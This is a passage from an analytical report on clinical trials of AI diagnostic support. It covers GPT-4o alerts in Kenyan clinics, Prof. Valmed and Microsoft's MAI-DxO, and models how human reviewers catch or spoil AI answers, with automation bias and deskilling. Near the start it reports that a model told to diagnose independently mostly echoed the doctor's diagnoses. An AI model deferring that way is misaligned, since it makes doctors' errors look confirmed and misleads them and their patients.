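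Doctors improved most on the final diagnosis and the next steps. After seeing the AI's second opinion, they scored higher on these in 36% of cases and lower in 8%.

The second opinion was also less independent than the researchers intended. They had told the model to make its own diagnoses before considering the doctor's answers, but in a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it was not given them. This matters most when the doctor is wrong, because a model that repeats the doctor's mistake appears to confirm it.

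Everett and colleagues credit the design for the improvement over Goh's trial, because the model alone scored about as well in both. That is plausible, but the doctors also differed, since 32% of those in Goh's trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in Everett's. The 75% baseline also came from the first answers of the second-opinion group, who then had another chance to think about each case. A second look might have helped them even without the AI. This cannot explain the gain in the group that saw the AI first, but no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the new instructions.

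According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, reviews published in 2026 suggest that clinicians with an LLM do better on average on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varies widely between models and types of case, and journals may be more likely to publish favourable studies.

### Faster answers that were no more accurate

Doctors in Goh's trial did not benefit from a model that was more accurate than they were. The 2026 ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based assistant for doctors that was little more accurate than the doctors themselves. In March 2025 it received the CE mark, which allows its maker to sell it for medical use in the European Union.

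According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), a team led by Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg randomised 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three cases with the chatbot Prof. Valmed or with their usual resources. The cases came from published reports of rare diseases that affect the joints, muscles or blood vessels. Only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. All 82 first gave an answer without help.

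| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The figures for accuracy before help come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time, the same as the doctors who used it. Doctors who looked things up in the usual way were just as accurate but took twice as long.

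Saving nearly two minutes per case is useful in a busy clinic. But the doctors' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% with the software, and they were still wrong in two cases out of three. Knitza's team also reports signs that many relied on it too much. Doctors in the other group were overconfident as well, so the software did not create the overconfidence. The study covered only three rare diseases, and the result may not hold for common ones.

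An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had nearly the opposite result. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) found that students with an LLM were more accurate than both students without one and the LLM alone. The students with an LLM spent 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the students without one. Perhaps they used the extra time to check the model's suggestions against the case, though they also differed in experience from the doctors in the later trial.

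### Microsoft's simulated patients

In most vignette trials, the doctor gets all the facts at once. Microsoft researchers tried to make the task more realistic in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The doctor or the AI had to ask questions and order tests one step at a time, and the researchers estimated what each case would have cost. Their system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), is software that coordinates the work of an existing LLM.

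| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median 12 years' experience) | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, costlier version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of MAI-DxO's advantage in accuracy over the physicians came from the underlying model, since o3 alone was right nearly four times as often as they were. Compared with o3 alone, MAI-DxO mainly saved money. Its cheaper version matched o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost.

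Experienced physicians solved only one case in five, so these cases were far harder than those in an ordinary clinic. The results give little evidence about who would do better with a sore throat or a bad back. A version of the research with two sets of cases has since passed peer review, but International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that it still used simulations instead of consultations with patients. The experiment also compared the system with physicians rather than having it assist them, so it cannot show whether doctors would use its advice well.

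Newer models do even better on written cases. Bokov and colleagues compared eight model pipelines on 190 difficult published cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol came first on every part of the assessment. Trials with real patients take much longer to run, and the largest one in this report tested the older GPT-4o.

### A safety net for clinical officers in Nairobi

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers therefore provide much of the primary care. They train for three years, complete a supervised internship, and then see patients on their own. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, employs more than 100 of them.

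Penda introduced the first version of its AI Consult tool in February 2024. Clinical officers had to click a button to get feedback, and did so in about 60% of visits. Penda's staff reviewed 100 of the tool's responses and judged none unsafe. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians later examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8%. If harmful advice had been that common in Penda's sample, its staff would almost certainly have seen several cases, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

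In 67 of those 115 records, the harmful advice ended up in the final notes. Clinical officers were otherwise reluctant to take the tool's suggestions, and left 62% of all notes unchanged. But in 118 visits, the tool's advice led them to remove every risk the reviewers had seen in the first draft.

The second version, from January 2025, works without a click. When the clinical officer finishes one part of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, and moves to the next, the system sends the notes to GPT-4o. Penda's instructions to the model describe Kenyan guidelines and the clinics' resources, and include examples of each kind of alert. GPT-4o sends back a colour, a reason and a suggested action in less than three seconds on average.

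- Green means that it found no problem, and a tick appears on the screen.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinical officer can open the message or ignore it.
- Red means a serious concern. A message interrupts the clinical officer, who has to acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision as it was.

Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described one yellow alert in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed this on any other day.

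The timing of alerts mattered. Penda first considered having the tool check the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinical officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda also had to make the tool more lenient about incomplete histories, because early versions raised too many red alerts.

GPT-4o receives only what the clinical officer writes down. Njeri's alert depended on someone recording the boy's heart rate, and Njeri heard the murmur herself.

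### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians at 15 clinics and compared their work with that of the others. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report the results for 39,849 visits. (The two groups in the paper add up to 39,579.)

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, helped to analyse and report it, and chose the 108 physicians who rated the care. Seven of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI and most of the others worked for Penda. The raters did not know which clinicians had used the tool or what the study was about, which reduces the risk that these interests affected the ratings.

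The physicians read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits and scored each part of the care from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers visits from March 1 onward, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
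| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. For treatment errors, the rates were about 57% and 50%. The tool prevented many errors, but many remained. The raters' standards were also uncertain, since two raters reading the same record agreed only somewhat more often than chance about whether it contained an error.

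In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left serious ("red") alerts unresolved about as often as the other group, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't display. Penda then made the alerts faster and more reliable, sent experienced colleagues to coach clinicians, and showed all of them how their response to red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. Treatment errors were 4% less common with the tool in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% less common afterwards. Because Penda improved the software and the coaching at about the same time, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

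The study is weakened by the fact that the raters saw only the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the largest improvement was in recording the patient's history. If a clinician asks about allergies but does not write down the answer, the rater sees an error. A prompt from the software would have removed that error without changing the care. This cannot explain all of the improvement, because the raters also saw fewer wrong medicines in the AI group.

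Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better, a gap that chance could explain. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call, and their answers may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had been given the medicine they wanted.

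### A randomised trial with patients' health as the outcome

A more rigorous trial of the tool's effect on patients' health began a few days after that study ended. Many of the researchers who had reviewed the first version ran the trial, with money from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

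The team randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, of whom 9,347 were in the main analysis. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group a patient was in, decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned referral to a hospital, a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription and death.

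The physicians also rated 2,000 sets of notes. Clinical officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77). The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish that AI Consult reduced treatment failure.

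### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The AI group did slightly worse than the other group in the raw figures and better after adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is that the two groups saw patients at a different mix of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group that works there more can have more failures even if its care is better.

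An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 40 of 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial adjusts for the clinic and for differences between clinical officers, since a few officers with many patients and many failures can distort a raw total.

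In the real trial, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. This pattern is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all the clinics.

The adjusted figure is the better one, and the researchers had planned to make it their main result, but it is still compatible with no effect. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that Michigan Public describes is a decrease in the adjusted odds. The AI group had eight more failures than the other group. The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of its senior authors, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

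### Better plans without better outcomes

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, argues that better reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. Penda's clinics also had less room to improve than most. They already audited their clinicians' work, and adherence to guidelines had risen to more than 90% after Penda introduced an earlier system of automatic reminders.

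Care may also have improved less than the notes suggest. The trial checked what clinical officers did for several common conditions and found no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group received the right decision about antibiotics, compared with 46% in the other group. Clinical officers with AI Consult diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, compared with 5.5% for those without it. Some of these comparisons involve few patients, so they could easily miss a real benefit. Even so, Agweyu and colleagues' claim of "strong evidence" of better care seems too strong for care itself, as opposed to documentation.

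Using GPT-4o for AI Consult cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Hospital admissions and deaths were about equally rare in the two groups, and the reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### One thousand red alerts

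The panel of family physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged both GPT-4o's advice and the clinical officer's response.

| | Share of 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% |
| Advice mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinical officer followed it fully | 19.5% |
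| Clinical officer followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinical officer did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel thought the clinical officer's decision whether to follow the advice was justified in 28.4% of cases and unjustified in 71.6%. It rated only 82 of the 1,000 pieces of advice neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice it considered mostly or definitely sound. At least 521 of these were decisions to follow the advice only in part or not at all.

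By the panel's standard, clinical officers would have made mistakes much less often if they had followed every red alert. They would also have followed the 42 pieces of bad advice, which letting a person overrule the software is meant to prevent. But in this sample, human review led officers to reject far more than 42 pieces of good advice.

That conclusion depends on the panel being right, and the panel was not present at the consultations. A clinical officer may know that a patient cannot pay for a test or has refused an injection. In Korom's study, one clinical officer complained of getting red alerts about injected medicines even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Njeri says she finds about half of the recommendations helpful and that the rest are seldom wrong. Following only part of the advice may sometimes have been a sensible compromise,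 although the panel evidently disagreed in most cases.

Clinicians might have responded better with more encouragement. A few months earlier, Penda's coaching and comparisons between colleagues had roughly halved the share of visits with unresolved red alerts. The trial added no such incentives because it was meant to show how the tool performs under ordinary conditions.

### GPT-4o with the public and with clinical officers

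The Kenyan trial and the British study by Bean and colleagues both tested GPT-4o. In both studies, people who used it did not do clearly better on the main outcome than those who didn't use it. The table compares the two studies.

| | Members of the public (Bean and colleagues) | Clinical officers (Agweyu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Imaginary, from a vignette | Real, and in the room |
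| Task | Name a possible condition and decide where to seek care | Diagnose and treat |
| What GPT-4o received | Whatever the user chose to type | Clinical notes, sent automatically |
| What it returned | A conversation | An alert with a reason and an action |
| Compared with | A web search or other usual source | A clinical officer without the tool |
| Main outcome | A correct answer | No treatment failure within 14 days |

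The public's rate of correct answers is not comparable to the 98% of Kenyan patients whose treatment did not fail, so the difference should not be credited to training. Every vignette that a member of the public misjudged counted as wrong, but a patient in Nairobi who got the wrong treatment for a cold usually recovered, and the visit counted as a success unless someone detected the mistake. Korom's raters found treatment errors in about half of the visits with AI Consult, yet only about 2% of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure.

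The software also differed slightly. The public used GPT-4o in 2024 without special instructions. Clinical officers used a release from May 2025 whose prompt included Kenyan guidelines and examples of good alerts.

In both settings, GPT-4o gave good advice more often than people acted on it. Members of the public often gave answers that left out a relevant condition GPT-4o had mentioned. Clinical officers fully followed only about a fifth of its red alerts, but they partly followed most of the others, and a red alert appears only when GPT-4o disagrees with something the user has already written.

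The information that GPT-4o received may matter as much as who was using it. Everett's doctors pasted in whole vignettes and scored about as well as the model did alone. The British participants described the vignette in their own words and often left out important facts. Doctors are also better at judging the reply, so the two studies cannot separate these explanations. Asking members of the public to paste in the whole vignette would show how much of their difficulty comes from describing the illness and how much from choosing among the answers.

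## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

The family physicians who examined red alerts in Kenya judged that clinical officers had rejected far more good advice than bad. A reviewer who can correct an AI's wrong answer can also overrule a right one, and which happens more often depends on both the AI's accuracy and the reviewer's skill.

### A simple model of review

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. The AI is right with probability *a*. When it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability *c*. When it is right, the reviewer spoils the answer with probability *f*. After review, the probability of a correct answer is:

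a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The first term is the correct answers the reviewer left alone, and the second is the errors the reviewer fixed. Review improves on the AI alone only when (1 − a)c is greater than af.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 cases when a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly changes a tenth of its correct answers (f = 0.1).

| | AI that is right 60% of the time | AI that is right 90% of the time |
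|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 600 | 900 |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 50 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 60 | 90 |
| Right after review | 740 (74%) | 860 (86%) |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but the better tool leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. This reviewer stops helping once the AI's accuracy exceeds c / (c + f), which is 83% here. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who fixes half its errors improves on it only if they spoil fewer than 3% of its correct answers.

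To do better than both the AI and the clinician working alone, a clinician reviewing the AI's answers has to be able to tell, at least some of the time, which ones are wrong. If the clinician accepts every answer, the result is only as accurate as the AI. If the clinician ignores the AI and is right in 80% of cases whatever it says, the result is always 80%.

The model treats all errors as equally bad. In the right-hand column, review fixes 50 answers and spoils 90. If the 50 were missed cancers and the 90 were healthy people who now need another scan, most patients would want the review. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) weights false alarms and misses separately. A clinician should then act when the odds of disease are higher than the weight of a false alarm divided by the weight of a miss. For example, when surgeons use a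 10% threshold with ADNEX, as they often do, they treat a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary major operation.

The model also treats c and f as fixed, but a reviewer may check less carefully after a tool has been right fifty times in a row, so c can fall as a rises. Clinicians and software may also find the same cases difficult, in which case c is lowest where the software is most often wrong. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, a reviewer can notice an error and still choose another wrong answer. The model also leaves out the reviewer's time, which is often what a clinic bought the software to save.

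### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can measure c by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

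| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right (1 − f) | Correct when it was wrong (c) | Overall, if 70% of suggestions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the formula to the 40 mammograms. The AI's suggestions were right for 28 of them, so a person who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the most experienced radiologists did better, by about one point.

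These values for c and f are rough. BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still pick the wrong rating. Radiologists also disagree about ratings even without software, and every image in the experiment came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the "spoiled" answers they would have got wrong anyway. Still, the difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions is too large for such disagreements to explain easily.

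An AI can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study of mammography, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also spent less time looking. Researchers suspected the same effect in older CAD software, where the absence of a mark seemed to reassure radiologists.

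Makers of medical AI often propose adding explanations to its advice so that clinicians can spot faulty reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice came from a standard model and some from deliberately biased models, one of which gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

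Half the participants also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray showing which areas influenced the model. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the biased models' heatmaps could highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as an old patient's low bone density.

| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | No heatmap | Heatmap |
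|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmap recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. It helps only if the clinician notices that it highlights bone instead of lung and concludes that the model's diagnosis is worthless, which few seem to have done. Based on these figures, biased advice without heatmaps would cancel the benefit of the standard model if about a fifth of all advice were biased.

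Other studies of explanations have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, an explanation made clinicians more likely to accept a wrong answer because it made the answer more convincing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a test in which AI raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain over AI alone.

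Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the vignettes.

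Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Both groups received correct advice on half the cases, so the drop in scores on the other half was probably about twice as large. The errors did harm even though consulting the chatbot was optional. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician. The training course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, and many errors still went undetected.

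These results seem to conflict with the broader literature. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that about 86% reported favourable results for people working with AI. But most of those studies measured average performance over a short period, with AI that was usually right. A clinician who follows such a tool without thinking will look better on average, but the average doesn't show what happens to the few patients for whom the tool is wrong. Experiments with planted errors have the opposite bias, because they contain many more mistakes than a good tool makes, and sometimes stranger ones. This makes them poor evidence of how many patients are harmed, though they are good evidence that clinicians miss errors.

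### When clinicians waste good advice

A reviewer can also fail by giving the AI too little weight. Agarwal's team showed chest X-rays to 227 professional radiologists, with or without the AI's estimated probability of each disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, a 2019 model trained on about 250,000 X-rays, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when both were compared with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

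The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, so they could use information that the AI lacked. The AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though the radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, but worsened the diagnoses of those who were sure.

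Extra information should not make a perfect reasoner worse, because they can ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the reasoning mistakes that best explained the pattern, and found two. The first is that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, which is called automation neglect and is the reverse of automation bias. The second is that they treated their own reading and the AI's as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

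Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that raises the probability to 75%, or odds of three to one. The AI also reports 75%. If the two readings were independent, the odds would multiply to nine to one, a probability of 90%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, the probability is still 75%, and a radiologist who raises it to 90% is counting the same evidence twice.

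In the researchers' model, automation neglect by itself cannot make the AI harmful. A radiologist who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm comes from radiologists treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two overlap. Simply telling them to trust the AI more would be a doubtful remedy, because they would still count the same evidence twice and the harm might get worse.

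Radiologists underweighted the AI in Agarwal's study but followed its mistakes in Dratsch's experiment. These findings are compatible. In the formula, f measures the good advice reviewers lose and c measures the bad advice they catch, and a reviewer can do badly on both. The AI's advice was also presented differently. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single suggested rating, after ten that had been perfect, while Agarwal's saw a list of probabilities, which are easier to discount. Neither result shows how radiologists in general treat AI. Together, they suggest that a campaign against over-reliance could raise both c and f and leave patients no better off.

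### Does experience help?

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for a rule that would let hospitals give AI only to the clinicians who gain from it. They studied the readings of 140 radiologists who had diagnosed chest X-rays with and without AI. Some improved with it and others got worse. On a scale where 100 points is the largest possible error, the effect of AI ranged from a 1.4-point reduction in error to a 1.3-point increase, compared with unaided errors of 6 to 14 points.

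Whether the AI helped the radiologists depended on its own accuracy, and they did worse when its prediction was far from the truth. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology, or having used AI tools before did not predict who would gain. The radiologists' accuracy without AI did not predict it reliably either.

Yu and colleagues also show how a study can wrongly conclude that weaker radiologists gain the most from AI. A radiologist who happens to misread several X-rays without AI will probably do better on them the next time, even without help, so if the second reading uses AI, the improvement will look like a benefit of the AI. The team found a strong link between poor unaided performance and large gains when they measured both on the same X-rays, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate sets.

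Other studies disagree on whether AI improves the performance of experts or non-experts more. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, nine studies found similar gains for both groups, six found larger gains for non-experts and two found larger gains for experts. The studies defined "expert" differently and covered different tasks. Most used surveys or simulations, and only two of the 45 took place in real clinics.

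The mixed count partly reflects differences between tasks. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that chatbots' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, who presumably knew the rare diseases already. In *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026) also report the largest gains among junior doctors and other non-specialists. AI consistently helped with hips, but it produced more false alarms with wrists and ribs, and it missed more neck and spine fractures than expert readers did. The value of *a* therefore differs by body part, even for one junior doctor using one program.

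Resisting bad advice is a separate ability, and the evidence suggests that experience helps. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, Dratsch's most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced group. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading advice nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology trainees on malignant breast cases, while the accuracy of trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. These two groups were at most a few years apart in their training, so specific practice at the task may matter more than seniority.

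However, experience only partly protects clinicians from the AI's mistakes. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Of the ten studies in Jackson's review that examined whether clinicians followed the advice, five found that experts followed it less often and five found no clear relationship with expertise. Following the advice less often isn't an advantage in itself, because most of the advice is usually good.

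### When checking is cheap

One plausible hypothesis is that clinicians review an AI's answers best when checking an answer takes much less effort than producing it. They can check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but they can check a probability of sepsis only by assessing the patient from the beginning.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians judge an AI's output better when it is easy to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. PRAIM's safety-net alerts, which pointed to one area of the mammogram, led radiologists to cancers they had just passed over.

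A test with brain scans shows that even a quick check of the AI's work requires skill. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). The software sometimes marked a harmless feature, such as a normal widening where one vessel branches off another.

| Readings of falsely marked scans that called them unremarkable | Without AI | With AI |
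|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced readers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced readers | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

All the readers could look at the marked spot in seconds. The inexperienced ones could not tell what it was, so they believed the mark. Nine readers is a small sample, but the pattern fits the idea that checking the AI requires both a place to look and the knowledge to judge what is there.

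Marks also do not help readers catch a cancer that the software misses. The software leaves nothing on the image to examine, so readers can catch the error only by reading the whole scan as carefully as they would without AI. The eye-tracking study suggests that readers do not read this carefully when they use AI.

An older experiment with prescribing software counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, and also acted on alerts that were wrong. Making the task more complex or interrupting participants did not change how often this happened. The paper also reports that attempts to make people verify the software's advice have had little success. The experiment does not rule the hypothesis out, because a complex task is not quite the same as an answer that is hard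 to check.

For now, the hypothesis holds for false alarms that point to something visible, when the reviewer knows the subject well, but not for misses. A direct test would give clinicians the same right and wrong AI answers with and without an easy way to verify them. Until that is done, a clinic can reasonably expect human reviewers to be better at catching the AI's false alarms than its misses.

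### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

The effects on clinicians discussed so far last only for the case at hand. Regular use of AI might also weaken clinicians' ability to work without it, which would lower c over the years even if the software stayed the same. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI highlights suspicious areas on the video as they appear.

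The doctor can easily check a highlighted spot by steering the camera towards it for a closer look. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which the software clearly helped doctors find adenomas. In the trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In the trial of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. The gain in the smaller trial was mostly in growths under 10 millimetres, which are less likely than large ones to become cancer. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed bowel cancer.

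A Polish study looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI caused the drop, doctors who had become used to its help were missing adenomas in about one in 17 patients they examined without it.

One possible reason for this is that doctors who expect a highlight to appear gradually search the screen less actively, and keep the habit when the AI is off. Trusting the AI when it highlights nothing cannot explain the result, because the software was not running.

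But a comparison of two periods cannot isolate the effect of AI, because other things may have changed between them. The later patients may have been younger, or may have had adenomas removed more recently, leaving fewer to find, and doctors may have been busier. Once a clinic has AI, the patients examined without it may also differ from those examined with it, particularly if staff prefer to use it for the patients they worry about most.

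Sánchez classes the finding as a "signal", meaning a result from a single study or weak design that calls for further research, and concludes that such evidence does not establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts. That seems right. The study is a good reason to look for loss of skill, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of the loss or show whether the skill would return after a few weeks without AI.

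Even if the whole drop were real, it would not show that patients are worse off with AI. The gains in the two trials, 14 and 9 percentage points, were larger than the 6-point fall, so a clinic that always has working software might still find more adenomas than before. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different hospitals. The loss would matter when the system fails, when a doctor moves to a hospital without it, or when the software misses an adenoma and only the doctor can catch it.

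Wang and Baiocchi set out how to measure such a loss. They define the skilling effect at a given time as a difference between two averages:

skilling effect = outcomes without AI, after using it until now − outcomes without AI, having never used it

If higher values mean better outcomes, a negative result means that using AI has weakened clinicians' unaided performance, and a positive one means that they have learned something from it. A proposed trial to estimate this would include some doctors who always have the AI, some who never do, and others who either gain or lose it at randomly chosen times. Because doctors without AI would be working during the same months, a change in patients or workload would affect them too and would not be mistaken for a loss of skill.

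The same design can also show whether clinicians come to rely on the AI more as they get used to it. The common alternative, which randomizes whether the doctor sees the advice for each patient, cannot do this well. Every doctor in such a trial sees the AI's advice for some patients, so even their decisions without it may differ from those of a doctor who has never used it.

### Changing when clinicians see the advice

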